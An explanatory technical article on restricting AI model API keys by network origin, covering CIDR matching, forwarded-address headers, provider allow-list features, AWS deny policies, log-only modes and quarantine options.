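# Checking AI API requests against registered network ranges: detection, quarantine and limits

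## What can a model API tell about where a request comes from?

Many companies use large language models by having their programs send requests over the internet to a provider that runs the models and returns the answers, such as OpenAI (the developer of the GPT models) or Anthropic (the developer of Claude). The programs send these requests through an application programming interface (API), and the network service that receives them is called an endpoint. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that belongs to the customer's account.

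A network-origin check adds a test of which network a request comes from. The customer registers the internet addresses its own systems use, known as the allow list, and the provider rejects requests from all other addresses "even if they include a valid API key", according to OpenAI's developer documentation page *IP allowlist*. Anthropic introduced a similar control for its API in beta on November 5, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. How useful the check is depends on what an address reveals about a caller.

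### From the program to the endpoint

Suppose a program runs on a company server with the internal address 10.0.0.10. To ask a model a question, the program sends a request in HTTP, the protocol of the web. The request has a body, which holds the question, and headers, which are short labelled lines of text. One header carries the API key. Both OpenAI's *API Overview* and Anthropic's *Authentication* give this header as `Authorization: Bearer` followed by the key, though Anthropic still accepts an older header, `x-api-key`. Other headers may specify the organisation, project or workspace the request should run under.

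The program sends all this over a connection encrypted with TLS, the protocol that also secures web pages. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for this type of header, requires TLS because anyone who could read the header in transit would have the credential. TLS hides the headers and the question from the machines along the route, but not the addresses on the outside of each packet, which routers need to deliver it.

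Each packet leaves the server with the source address 10.0.0.10, which is of no use outside the company because it comes from a private block that any organisation may reuse internally. A router at the edge of the network therefore replaces the address, a step called network address translation (NAT). *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* (Srisuresh and Egevang, 2001) gives an example in which a machine at 10.0.0.10 opens a connection from port 3017. A port is a number that distinguishes one of a machine's connections from another. The router rewrites the address and port to 138.76.28.4, which is unique on the internet, and 1024. When the reply arrives at port 1024, the router restores the original address and port and passes the reply inward, without requiring changes to either machine.

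Every other machine in the company can share 138.76.28.4 in the same way. LibreTexts' *Network Address Translation* gives the example of a household whose two computers share a single address from its internet provider. The company's shared public address is its egress address, the only one of its addresses that reaches the endpoint. One drawback of NAT, according to Srisuresh and Egevang, is that an IP address no longer has the same meaning from one end of a connection to the other.

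A company may well have more than one egress address. Srisuresh and Egevang describe a private network with two exits to different internet providers. A virtual private network (VPN), a firewall or a proxy (a server that passes on other machines' traffic) can also change the address. OpenAI therefore tells customers to look up their address as it appears after all of these devices, using the same network path as the program itself. A developer's own computer can have a different public address from the production service.

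The endpoint receives text written by the caller and an address supplied by the network. The address belongs to the last device that rewrote the packets. It does not identify the server, program or person making the request, and everyone who shares a network exit has the same address. It is still harder to falsify than a header, because the endpoint sends its replies to that address. A caller who put someone else's address on the packets could not complete the opening exchange of the connection or read the model's answer.

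### Why a copied key works

The "Bearer" in the header refers to a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt define as one that anyone who has it can use in the same way as any other holder. The caller does not have to prove anything else. Other schemes require the caller to prove that they hold a cryptographic key, typically by signing a message with a key that never leaves the caller's machine. A bearer token is sent in full with each request, so anyone who copies it can use it as the owner does.

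Jones and Hardt wrote their standard for OAuth, in which a server issues access tokens to programs. Their sample token lasts 3,600 seconds. API keys use the same header but often last much longer. Anthropic lets customers choose an expiry time when they create a key, with presets from three hours to 30 days, and also offers "Never" unless the organisation has set a maximum. A copied key works as well as the original until the key expires or someone disables it. The original keeps working too, so the owner may notice nothing until the usage figures look wrong.

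Keys can be copied from many places. Anyone who visits a web page can read a key in that page's code, so Anthropic tells developers to call its API from their own servers, and OpenAI warns against putting keys in browsers and apps. Jones and Hardt discourage putting tokens in web addresses because servers are very likely to log those addresses. OpenAI can revoke a key within a few seconds, but only after someone learns of the leak.

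A thief can copy an API key, so customers have reason to want a second condition that copying alone does not meet. OpenAI offers an allow list to all API customers, and its help article gives reduced exposure after a key leak as one reason to use it. OpenAI also warns there that the list "does not fully prevent all forms of misuse" and should accompany secure storage and regular replacement of keys. Anthropic describes the benefit as a limit on where a leaked key can be used, which is about right, since the key still works for anyone who can send from a registered address.

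### Addresses and ranges

IPv4 is the older of the two versions of the internet protocol in use. An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, so there are 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion. People write each address as four numbers between 0 and 255.

Customers can register addresses one at a time or in blocks. The notation for blocks comes from classless inter-domain routing (CIDR), a plan for distributing internet addresses that Fuller and Li (2006), in *Classless Inter-domain Routing (CIDR)*, set out. A CIDR range consists of an address, a slash and the number of leading bits that every address in the block has in common. The remaining bits can take any value, so a range with *n* common bits contains 2^(32−*n*) addresses. The egress address from the example above lies in each of these ranges:

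| CIDR range | Bits in common | Free bits | Number of addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138.76.28.4/32 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| 138.76.28.0/24 | 24 | 8 | 256 |
| 138.76.0.0/16 | 16 | 16 | 65,536 |

A smaller number after the slash means a bigger block, which confuses people. A company whose only egress address is 138.76.28.4 could register 138.76.0.0/16, and all its requests would succeed. But it would also have admitted 65,535 other addresses, many of which might belong to strangers. OpenAI permits 50 entries in a list and Anthropic 1,000 per organisation, but these limits don't prevent the problem because a single entry can be a whole range.

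IPv6, the newer version, uses 128-bit addresses. *IP Version 6 Addressing Architecture* (Hinden and Deering, 2006) specifies that they are written as eight groups of up to four hexadecimal digits, separated by colons, and that a double colon can replace one run of zeros. The slash works as in IPv4, except that a /*n* range contains 2^(128−*n*) addresses. A single address is a /128, while a /32 contains 2^96 addresses, roughly 8 followed by 28 zeros. An administrator who has learned from IPv4 that "/32" means one machine could therefore mistake this enormous range for a single address.

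Hinden and Deering also set aside the last 64 bits of an ordinary public IPv6 address to identify machines within a local network, and they mention using temporary values for those bits to protect privacy. A machine that changes its address this way would soon no longer match a list of single addresses, so the sensible entry for it is the local network's whole /64.

Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*, a help page for Enterprise plan customers, gives 10.0.0.0/8 and 2001:db8::/32 as sample allow list entries. The IPv4 sample only illustrates the notation. It is a block of private addresses, and network address translation (NAT) replaces these with public addresses before a request crosses the public internet.

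### Who is calling, what they may do, and from which network

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. An API key is used for both. Anthropic's types of key differ in the identity they authenticate. A personal key acts as the user who created it, with that user's roles and permissions. A service account key acts as an account the customer set up for a program, and the older workspace key is not tied to a particular user or service account. Whether a key works in one workspace or several is a matter of authorisation. Jones and Hardt assign different error codes to the two kinds of failure, 401 when a token has expired or is otherwise invalid and 403 when the token is valid but the request needs higher privileges.

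An allow list checks only which network a request comes from, not who sent it or whether they are authorized to make it. If an employee uses her own key from a hotel whose address is not on the list, the provider will refuse her request even though she is authorized to make it. A visitor in the company's office who has copied her key can get through if the office sends visitors' traffic out through the registered address.

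OpenAI makes the same point about traffic in the opposite direction, when its products call a customer's servers. The customer can admit those calls by address, but OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* says that the address identifies a network that OpenAI operates, "not a specific user or workspace", and does not replace authentication or authorisation. Error codes can blur the distinction between an address and a credential. When OpenAI refuses an API request because of its address, it returns 401, the code that Jones and Hardt assigned to invalid tokens, so a developer has to read the accompanying message to learn that the key was not the problem.

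### Similar controls with other purposes

Two other controls also involve lists and company networks, and neither does anything about a leaked key.

Where a company blocks outgoing connections by default, an administrator has to open the company's firewall to a provider before any program can reach it. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists the fixed addresses for this purpose: 160.79.104.0/23 and 153.61.224.0/22 in IPv4 (1,536 addresses in total), and one range in IPv6. A firewall rule with these entries controls only where the company's machines may connect, so it doesn't stop a thief who has copied the company's key from using it on another network.

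The same page has a separate list for connections that Anthropic makes outward, for example when Claude uses a tool on a customer's server. The two lists are easy to confuse because the outbound range, 160.79.104.0/21, starts at the same address as one of the inbound ranges but is four times the size. Anthropic says that its services share the outbound range and that it doesn't offer dedicated outbound addresses to individual organisations, so a customer who allows the range also allows calls made on behalf of others.

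Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes the other control, which is mainly meant to keep staff from using personal accounts on the company network. The company sends its traffic through a proxy that decrypts each request to Anthropic, adds a header listing the permitted organisations' identifiers, and re-encrypts the request. Anthropic then refuses any request from an account whose organisation is not listed. The rule applies to API keys as well as browser sign-ins.

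Here the list contains accounts, including the company's own, so someone who used the company's stolen key from inside the building would pass. A thief's requests from outside would not go through the proxy at all, and Anthropic applies only its standard authentication to requests from networks without the header. To restrict the key wherever it is used, the provider has to enforce a list of the customer's addresses.

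### Allow lists and deny lists

A provider that uses an allow list admits only the addresses on it, whereas one that uses a deny list admits every address except those on it. An address that nobody has considered therefore gets through only with a deny list. If the list is a single IPv4 /24, which has 256 addresses, an allow list shuts out the other 4,294,967,040. A deny list shuts out only the 256, and a caller using one of them can return by moving to any address outside the range.

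An omission from an allow list is also more likely to be noticed than one from a deny list. If a customer leaves one of its offices off an allow list, the staff there lose access and will probably complain. Anthropic warns Enterprise customers about this loss of access. An attacker whose address is missing from a deny list gets in and has no reason to report it.

An allow list is practical only where legitimate callers send requests from a few stable addresses. OpenAI recommends it for production systems with "fixed or well-defined network egress". It does not suit a phone app that calls the model directly, because phones use whatever network is nearby and the developer has no range to register. A provider that sells to the general public likewise cannot list all its future customers' addresses in advance, so to block particular callers by address, it has to use a deny list.

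## How does an endpoint check a request against registered ranges?

Comparing an address with a list takes a few lines of code. Making sure that the endpoint compares the right address with the right list is harder. Ory's *IP restrictions*, a documentation page from a company that makes login and access-control software, explains how one product does both. The product, Talos, verifies API keys, and each key can have its own allow list. Any endpoint with a similar control has to go through roughly these steps:

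1. **Establish the source address.** Take it from the network connection or, if the request came through the operator's own proxy, from a header that the proxy wrote.
2. **Normalise the address.** Convert it from text to a number, and turn an IPv4 address in IPv6 form back into plain IPv4.
3. **Find the list.** Look up the API key, then the allow list for that key or for the project or organisation it belongs to.
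4. **Test membership.** Compare the address with each range until one matches or the list ends.
5. **Combine the result with the key check.** Accept the request only if the address matches and the key is valid and has the necessary permissions.
6. **Respond and record.** Process the request or return an error, and log the decision.

Talos looks up the key and checks its status and expiry before it checks the address. Every endpoint has to look up the key before step 4, because two customers with different lists can send requests from the same address. A firewall can drop packets by address alone, but an endpoint can check an address against a customer's own list only after it has decrypted the request and read the key.

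If Talos can't determine an address, it refuses the request, which engineers call failing closed. Ory made rate limits fail open instead, so that an outage of the limiter doesn't stop legitimate traffic. Talos also repeats the address check on every request, even when it has cached the key's details from an earlier one. Otherwise, someone who had stolen the key could use it from any address shortly after the owner had used it.

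### The membership test in binary

Suppose a customer has registered 203.0.113.64/27. Every address in this range has the same first 27 bits. The first three numbers, 203.0.113, account for 24 of them, which leaves the first three bits of the last number to compare:

| Address | Last number in binary | First three bits | In the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.64 (start of the range) | 01000000 | 010 | Yes |
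| 203.0.113.77 | 01001101 | 010 | Yes |
| 203.0.113.97 | 01100001 | 011 | No |

The other five bits can take any value, so the range has 2^5 = 32 addresses and runs from 203.0.113.64 to 203.0.113.95. The address 203.0.113.97 is outside the range, two addresses past its end.

Software usually makes this comparison with a mask, a number that has a 1 in every position that must match and a 0 everywhere else. The mask for a /27 is 255.255.255.224, since 224 is 11100000 in binary. The operation AND keeps an address's bits where the mask has a 1 and sets the rest to 0. An address *a* is in the range that starts at *r* and has mask *m* if

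*a* AND *m* = *r* AND *m*

The last number of 203.0.113.77 is 77, and 77 AND 224 gives 64. Since 64 AND 224 also gives 64, the address is in the range. For 203.0.113.97 the result is 96, so that address is outside the range. The same check works for IPv6 addresses, which have 128 bits.

A request passes if it matches any one range. Checking a list of 1,000 entries takes at most 1,000 of these comparisons, which is very little work for a computer. OpenAI expects its allow list to add minimal delay, typically on a caller's first requests.

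The endpoint should compare addresses as numbers, not as text. A text search for addresses starting with "203.0.113.7" would also match 203.0.113.77, and no such search can express a /27 range. IPv6 addresses cause more trouble because the same address can be written in several ways.

Some servers that accept both IPv4 and IPv6 report an IPv4 caller as a 128-bit address such as ::ffff:203.0.113.77, which consists of 80 zeros, 16 ones and the 32 bits of the IPv4 address. Talos uses the standard library of the Go programming language to convert these addresses, so Ory can promise that the range 10.0.0.0/8 matches ::ffff:10.0.0.1. Without the conversion, an endpoint would find no match, and would refuse a legitimate caller if it used an allow list or admit a blocked caller if it used a deny list.

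Normalising doesn't help a caller that actually connects over IPv6, because its IPv6 address is unrelated to its IPv4 address. Novita AI, which sells access to AI models through an API, lets customers register only IPv4 addresses. Once a customer has registered one, calls that leave its network over IPv6 fail, even from a server whose IPv4 address is on the list.

### Finding the source address behind a load balancer

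A server that callers connect to directly can read the source address from the connection. Large services, however, usually have a load balancer in front, a machine that accepts connections from the internet and distributes the requests among many servers. The load balancer opens its own connection to one of the servers, so the source address on that second connection is the load balancer's. Comparing this address with a customer's registered ranges would not show whether the request came from the customer's network.

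The load balancer, or another proxy in front of the server, usually solves this by writing the caller's address into a header, most commonly `X-Forwarded-For`. Talos can also read product-specific headers, such as Cloudflare's `Cf-Connecting-Ip`, and the operator chooses which header it uses.

Callers can write these headers too. Suppose a thief at 198.51.100.9 has stolen a key that works only from 203.0.113.64/27, and adds `X-Forwarded-For: 203.0.113.77` to the request. Unlike a false source address on the packets, a false header costs the thief nothing, since the replies still come back over the real connection. Whether the trick works depends on what the proxy does with the header:

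- If the proxy replaces the header, the server receives only 198.51.100.9 and refuses the request.
- If the proxy adds the address it observed to the end, the server receives `203.0.113.77, 198.51.100.9`. A server that reads the last entry refuses the request, while one that reads the first entry accepts it.
- If the proxy leaves an existing header alone, the server receives only the forged address and accepts the request.

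When Talos is set to use `X-Forwarded-For`, it reads the first entry, so the setting is safe only behind a proxy that discards any value the caller sent. Ory recommends the setting for use behind "a standard reverse proxy", but many proxies append to the header by default, which leaves the caller's value first.

When a request passes through several of the operator's proxies, each one adds the address of the machine that connected to it to the end of the header. The server can find the source by reading backwards from the end and skipping the operator's own proxies. If the header is `203.0.113.77, 198.51.100.9, 192.0.2.10` and 192.0.2.10 is the operator's outer proxy, the server skips that entry and takes 198.51.100.9 as the source. The caller supplied everything further left. This method only works if callers can't bypass the proxies, so the server must also refuse connections from anywhere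 else.

A missing header can be as harmful as a forged one. When the header the operator selected is empty, Talos uses the address of the connection. Behind a proxy, that is the proxy's address. Suppose a key's list contains 10.0.0.0/8, one of the sample ranges in Ory's documentation, and the proxy's internal address is 10.0.0.5. If the proxy stopped sending the header, every caller with the key would pass the check. Ory's documentation presents failing closed as protection against misconfigured proxies, but failing closed wouldn't block these requests, because Talos would still have an address to test.

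Anthropic's Tenant Restrictions, which keep staff from using personal accounts on a company network, also depend on a header from a trusted proxy. Anthropic tells companies to have the proxy overwrite the header on every request, not just add it when it is missing. Otherwise, an employee could send a header that permitted a personal account, and the proxy would leave it in place. Anthropic also rejects requests that contain two copies of the header, returning a 400 error, so there is no ambiguity about which copy applies.

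Model providers run their own load balancers, so their customers don't have to configure this step unless they run a gateway, which is a server that holds a company's model API keys and forwards its users' requests to providers. The gateway can check its users' addresses against its own list, with all the precautions above. The provider then separately checks the egress address, which is the same for all the gateway's users.

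### Which list applies to a key

A customer may want stricter rules for production servers than for test systems, so some providers allow more than one list. At OpenAI, an organisation can divide its account into projects, each with its own keys, and can enable an allow list for the whole organisation or for a single project. If a project has an active list, OpenAI uses only that list for the project and ignores the organisation's.

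Suppose the organisation's list contains the office range 203.0.113.64/27, and a project's list contains only a production server at 198.51.100.20. A developer in the office who tries one of that project's keys gets an error, even though the organisation's list includes the office. If a project's list is wider than the organisation's, the project's keys work from more places than the organisation's list allows. The organisation's list is therefore a default for projects without their own list, and a security team that wants to know where its keys work has to check every project.

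Turnkey, which manages cryptographic keys for digital wallets, applies the same rule to individual API keys, so a key's own list overrides the organisation's. In Amazon's cloud, by contrast, several policies can apply to one request, and if any of them denies it, no other can allow it. Adding a second restriction can therefore only shrink the set of places a credential works from.

Providers also treat an empty list differently. At Novita AI, an empty list is the default and lets the key work from anywhere. At Turnkey, enabling an organisation's list with no ranges in it blocks all API traffic. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the result depends on a separate default setting. According to Microsoft's *Configure Foundry Tools virtual networks*, network rules have no effect until the customer sets the default to deny, and setting it to deny without any rules blocks everyone. A script that empties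 a list by deleting old entries could therefore block all traffic at one provider and let a key work from anywhere at another.

A change to a list may not take effect immediately. At OpenAI it can take up to 15 minutes, so a customer moving to a new internet provider should register the new address before switching. If a key is stolen, revoking it is quicker than deleting a compromised range, which might stay usable for 15 minutes.

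Credentials made from other credentials can keep an old list of allowed addresses for longer. When Talos issues a temporary token from an API key, it copies the key's list into the token. If the key had no list then, the token works from any address until it expires, even if the owner later restricts the key. Ory suggests issuing a new token whenever the caller's network changes, or checking addresses at a gateway.

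### The error message and the log

When a request fails the address test, OpenAI returns HTTP 401 with `ip_not_authorized`, and Novita AI returns HTTP 403 with `ip_access_denied`. OpenAI describes `ip_not_authorized` as an error code, but the sample response in its help article puts it in a field named `type` and has no `code` field, so a developer who wants an alert for these errors should look at real responses first.

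A specific error saves legitimate users a lot of time, but it also helps thieves. The message in OpenAI's sample is "Your IP is not authorized to access this organization." The endpoint must recognise the key before it can choose an organisation's list, so a thief who receives this message can infer that the key belongs to a real account and that only the address is wrong. The thief then has a reason to try the key again from a different network. An endpoint could return the same vague error for every failure, but that would confuse more customers.

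A useful log entry would contain the time, an identifier for the key (never the key itself), the source address after step 2, the list that applied and the decision. If the endpoint is behind a proxy, the entry should also include the forwarded-address header as it arrived, because a registered address at the front and an unregistered one at the end suggest that someone tried to forge it. The log also allows a log-only mode, in which the endpoint records the requests it would have refused but lets them through.

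### What the providers offer

Anthropic has two versions of the control. In the first, customers on Enterprise plans send their ranges to Anthropic, which adds them to the account and checks the source address of every authenticated request against them. The newer version, still in beta, lets customers edit a list themselves in the Claude Console, the website for managing API accounts. Anthropic applies this list to "covered services", so a customer has to find out which services those are before relying on it.

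The big cloud companies also host models, and they check requests through their general network controls. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, comes under the rules for Foundry Tools. Microsoft accepts up to 100 IP rules per resource, all IPv4. It rejects private ranges such as 10.0.0.0/8, which catches internal addresses registered by mistake. It also rejects ranges with a /31 or /32 prefix, so customers have to enter single addresses without a slash. Talos uses the /32 form, so a list copied from one system to the other would need editing.

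Google Cloud's *Allow public endpoint access to protected resources* shows how a company can restrict access to Gemini models. An administrator first creates an access level, a named condition that here requires a request to come from an address in the company's public range. The administrator then creates a service perimeter, a boundary around chosen projects and services, and attaches the access level to it. Requests from outside the perimeter to the Agent Platform API, which serves the models, must meet the condition. Where projects share a network, Google Cloud advises putting the project that owns the network inside the same perimeter, because otherwise the company's own machines appear to be outside.

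Amazon Bedrock is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several developers. Customers restrict access to it with the same permission policies they use for the rest of AWS. A policy can test properties of a request, which AWS calls condition keys (unrelated to API keys). The condition key for the source address is `aws:SourceIp`. It works only with public addresses, and AWS omits it when a request comes through a private endpoint, a connection that stays inside AWS's network.

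| Control | What a list applies to | Details | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A project or the whole organisation | 50 entries; changes take up to 15 minutes; HTTP 401 with `ip_not_authorized` | Sign-in and the management website; not compatible with private endpoints |
| Anthropic, Claude Console (beta) | The organisation | 1,000 entries, IPv4 or IPv6 | Services outside the covered set |
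| Anthropic, Enterprise plans | The organisation | Customer sends its ranges to Anthropic | Accounts outside the organisation, such as personal ones |
| AWS, including Amazon Bedrock | The users, roles or resources under the policy | Condition on `aws:SourceIp`; public IPv4 or IPv6 | Private endpoints, which need a different condition |
| Google Cloud | Projects inside a service perimeter | Access level with a public CIDR range | Services that the administrator did not restrict |
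| Microsoft, Azure | A single resource | 100 IP rules, IPv4 only; default must be deny | Configuration tools; trusted Azure services, if the customer exempts them |
| Novita AI | A single API key | 100 entries, IPv4 only; HTTP 403 with `ip_access_denied` | Billing and key-policy operations |

The most serious gap is in account management. OpenAI's list doesn't apply to sign-in, so someone who steals an administrator's password could sign in from anywhere and add an address to the list. Novita AI also doesn't restrict by address the operations that read and change a key's network policy. On Azure, an administrator can still configure a resource through the web portal or command-line tools even when the network rules block all requests for data. Without this kind of access, an administrator who registered the wrong range would have no way to correct it, but it makes the allow list only as secure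 as the administrator's account.

Other products that a company uses from the same provider may need their own lists. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes one for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces and another for the Compliance API, which gives organisations records from their workspaces. A company that uses both of these as well as the main API has three lists to update when its egress address changes. OpenAI also reminds customers to check the addresses of their disaster-recovery systems before enabling a list for the API. Those systems may send no requests for months, so a missing entry could go unnoticed until an emergency.

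Exceptions for a provider's own services are another gap. With the rules on, Azure blocks requests from other Azure services, which can break applications that combine them. Microsoft therefore lets customers exempt a few services, including Azure Machine Learning and Azure Search. An exempt service must still prove its identity and have a suitable role, but it can send requests from any address.

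### An AWS deny statement, clause by clause

AWS customers have to write their own rules for checking where a request comes from. The simplest example from AWS uses the operator `NotIpAddress` on `aws:SourceIp` to deny every action on every resource, including calls to models on Bedrock, if the source address is outside both 192.0.2.0/24 and 203.0.113.0/24. The rule doesn't grant access, so a caller inside the ranges still needs another policy that allows the request.

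This version refuses every request a company sends through a private endpoint. AWS calls these VPC endpoints, after the virtual private cloud (VPC), a customer's own network inside AWS. Requests through them have no `aws:SourceIp`, and AWS treats a missing address as outside the ranges.

AWS's *Use scalable controls to help prevent access from unexpected networks* has a longer statement that deals with this. It protects data in Amazon S3, the company's file storage service. The opening lines set the effect to deny and apply it to all S3 actions, by anyone, on any resource. Five conditions follow, and AWS denies the request only if all five are true:

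| Operator | Condition key and value | True when |
|---|---|---|
| `NotIpAddressIfExists` | `aws:SourceIp`: the company's ranges | The address is outside the ranges or missing |
| `StringNotEqualsIfExists` | `aws:VpceOrgID`: the company's AWS organisation | The request came through another organisation's VPC endpoint or through none |
| `StringNotEqualsIfExists` | `aws:PrincipalTag/network-perimeter-exception`: true | The caller has no exemption tag |
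| `BoolIfExists` | `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService`: false | The caller is not an AWS service acting under its own identity |
| `BoolIfExists` | `aws:ViaAWSService`: false | No AWS service is making the request on a caller's behalf |

The denial applies only if all five conditions are true. A request from an employee in the office makes the first condition false. A request through the company's VPC endpoint has no public source address, so the first condition is true, but the second is false and the denial does not apply. If a thief uses stolen credentials on a home connection, the request comes from an address outside the ranges and does not go through a VPC endpoint or involve an AWS service acting for the company. Unless the credentials belong to an exempt role, all five conditions are true and AWS denies the request.

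The ending `IfExists` makes a condition true when the request doesn't contain the value it tests. It changes nothing for the two operators with "Not" in their names, because AWS already treats those as true when the value is missing. With `BoolIfExists` in the fourth condition, the denial also covers anonymous requests, which have no AWS credentials and, according to AWS, no `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` value. With plain `Bool`, the condition would be false for these requests and the denial wouldn't apply.

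In an allow statement, the same `IfExists` ending has the opposite effect. Suppose a policy uses `IpAddressIfExists` to allow requests from the company's ranges. A request through a stranger's VPC endpoint has no public source address, so the condition is true and the policy allows it. Copying a condition from a deny statement into an allow statement can therefore make a check that failed closed fail open.

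The last three conditions exist because AWS services also send requests to one another. CloudTrail, which records account activity, writes its logs to S3 under its own service identity, and the fourth condition exempts it. AWS warns that without that exception, a deny statement might accidentally block such services, because AWS removes some network details from calls between services.

The fifth condition covers forward access sessions, in which a service uses a caller's permissions to make a further request. AWS's guidance on whether these need an exception is not entirely consistent. According to the page with the simplest example, such requests keep the original caller's IP address, so a policy that tests only `aws:SourceIp` doesn't need one, but in a support article AWS recommends pairing `aws:SourceIp` with `aws:ViaAWSService`. The longer statement needs the exception in any case, because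 AWS does not preserve the VPC or VPC endpoint of the original request. Without it, an employee's program that reached another service through the company's VPC endpoint would fail when that service tried to read from S3.

When a service uses a role that the customer created for it, neither of the two service conditions exempts the request. The customer instead exempts it by adding the tag `network-perimeter-exception` to the role. Anyone who can tag roles can therefore exempt a role from the network check, so permission to set this tag also needs to be restricted.

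The exception for forward access sessions leaves a way around the statement. A thief outside the company's networks could ask another AWS service to read the files, and the statement would exempt that service's request to S3. The statement also doesn't restrict the thief's request to that service, because it isn't an S3 action. The company needs a further policy for the other service, or a broad one like the simplest example.

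Adapting the longer statement to Bedrock takes more than changing the service name. AWS supports `aws:VpceOrgID` only for certain services, and Bedrock is not among those it lists for the closely related `aws:VpceAccount`. AWS warns that enforcing `aws:VpceOrgID` on an unsupported service might prevent developers from using that service, and suggests the older `aws:SourceVpc` or `aws:SourceVpce` for a wider range of services. A policy that uses either of these older keys has to list individual networks or endpoints, so the customer must update it whenever it adds or removes one.

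## What happens to a request from an unregistered address?

An endpoint can process a request from an unregistered address as usual and log the mismatch (log-only mode), refuse the request, or use some form of quarantine. Quarantine means isolating a suspect request, credential or caller so that it can do little harm while someone investigates.

The simplest response is to refuse the request. The model never runs, so a thief gets no answers and uses none of the owner's budget. But a legitimate program whose egress address has changed also gets an error, and retrying from the same address won't help. Anthropic tells Enterprise users who think it has blocked them by mistake to contact their IT administrator. A program can't do that, so its owner may first hear about the problem from customers. Google and Microsoft therefore let administrators test a rule before enforcing it.

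### Log-only and enforced modes

Google calls its log-only mode a dry run. It applies to the service perimeters that can restrict access to Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Dry run mode for service perimeters*, Google checks each request against the enforced rules, which decide what happens to it, and then makes a second evaluation against a trial version of the rules. The trial version affects only the log:

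| Enforced rules | Trial rules | Result for the caller | Dry run entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Request goes through | No |
| Allow | Deny | Request goes through | Yes, with `metadata.dryRun` set to True |
| Deny | Allow | Refusal | No |
| Deny | Deny | Refusal | No |

Suppose a company's perimeter admits 203.0.113.0/24, and an administrator wants to narrow this to 203.0.113.64/27. Access levels, which hold the address ranges, have no dry run mode, so the administrator has to create a second access level with the narrower range and attach it to the perimeter's dry run rules. A request from 203.0.113.200, which is outside the narrower range, then still succeeds but creates a dry run log entry that the administrator can use to find out who sent it.

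Dry run is less useful for testing a wider range. The enforced rules refuse the requests that the new range would admit, so those requests leave no dry run entries. The administrator has to find them in the ordinary log of refusals.

Azure OpenAI's version is part of a network security perimeter, a boundary around a customer's Azure resources that is still in preview. Microsoft's *Add an Azure OpenAI service to a network security perimeter (preview) (classic)* describes two modes. Learning mode, the default, logs traffic that the rules would have denied, while enforced mode denies everything the rules don't explicitly allow. In learning mode, the resource's older public access setting still controls who can connect, so a resource that was open to the internet stays open.

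Microsoft recommends starting in learning mode, reviewing the log and adding any missing rules before switching to enforcement. The administrator should then test the rules by deploying a model or sending it a chat message, and return to learning mode if the test fails. The first log entries can take up to 15 minutes to appear after an administrator turns on logging, so an empty log during that time doesn't mean the rules are right.

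A trial reveals only the callers that send requests while it lasts, so a two-week trial could miss a job that runs at the end of each month. If a thief is already using the key, the thief's address will appear in the log alongside those of forgotten offices, and an administrator who registers every logged address will register the thief's too. Someone in the company should be able to account for each address before it goes on the list.

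OpenAI's allow list settings include a Check tool that tests one address against the configured entries. It helps an administrator who already knows which addresses to test, whereas a log-only mode can reveal addresses that nobody remembered.

Google suggests that customers who can't resolve the problems with a perimeter can keep it in dry run mode and watch the log for unexpected entries, which could indicate data theft. Dry run doesn't block requests, so someone has to read the log and be able to act on it.

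### What a log record needs

The log columns that Microsoft describes for Azure OpenAI mainly concern the rule. They give the profile (a named set of rules), the rule that matched, the version of the rules and the source address. AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* includes a sample record from AWS's CloudTrail log with more detail about the caller. The record gives the time, user, operation, model and user agent (a header a program sends to identify itself), and has a field for the source address and a flag showing that the caller used an API key.

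An investigator needs both kinds of information. This invented record combines them, for a customer that has registered 203.0.113.64/27:

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-12-03 02:14:07 UTC | Puts events in order |
| Request identifier | req-58213 | Matches this entry with other logs |
| Key identifier | key-0417 | Identifies the key without revealing it |
| Result of key check | Valid; project "support-bot" | Shows whether the caller has a working key |
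| Source address | 198.51.100.9 | Shows the network the request came from |
| Forwarded-address header, as received | 203.0.113.77, 198.51.100.9 | Reveals an attempt at forgery |
| Allow list and version | production, version 12 | Shows which ranges applied at the time |
| Mode and decision | Log-only; would refuse | Shows whether the request went through |
| Model and operation | Large model, streamed answer | Helps to estimate the cost |
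| User agent | curl/8.11.1 | Suggests which program sent the request |

The most important result of the checks is that this caller has a working key. Public endpoints get many requests with no key or an invented one, and these are harmless. The caller also tried to present 203.0.113.77 as the source address, which suggests some knowledge of the registered range.

The user agent is weaker evidence because the caller sets it. If the support bot normally uses a Python library, a request from the command-line tool curl looks suspicious. But a thief can copy the usual user agent, so a match doesn't prove that the request is legitimate.

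The request log includes the allow list's version because lists change. OpenAI records changes in a separate audit log, with events for creating, updating, deleting and deactivating allow lists and for creating keys. An investigator who compares the two logs can see, for example, that someone added an address to the list ten minutes before the first request came from it.

### Four meanings of quarantine

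"Quarantine" can refer to at least four measures, and only some of them exist as documented features:

| Measure | Effect on the caller | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the request for review | Waits until a reviewer decides | Possible design |
| Restrict the credential | Some or all actions fail | AWS and Google Cloud document it |
| Send the caller to a decoy or limited service | Gets false, weaker or fewer answers | Possible design for a model endpoint |
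| Isolate the records | None | Microsoft documents log export; the customer has to protect the copy |

Holding a request works best for batch jobs, where the customer submits a file of requests and collects the answers later, so an extra half hour may not matter. In a chat, a person is waiting, and the program that sent the request will probably time out after a minute or two and send it again, which puts a duplicate in the queue. If a support bot sends 200 requests a minute and a review takes 30 minutes, 6,000 requests will be waiting when the review ends, most of them from customers who have left.

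The endpoint sends a streamed answer in pieces as the model produces them, and it can't recall a piece it has sent. The review therefore has to finish before the first piece goes out, which removes the advantage of streaming. Holding requests also means storing their text, which may be confidential, for reviewers to see.

A limited service might offer only a small model with a low spending cap. A decoy service would accept the stolen key and return made-up answers so that investigators could watch the thief. But the caller may be legitimate, such as a hospital program that has moved to a new network. That program would receive false answers without any error message, which is much worse than a refusal. A decoy therefore makes sense only for a key that no legitimate program uses.

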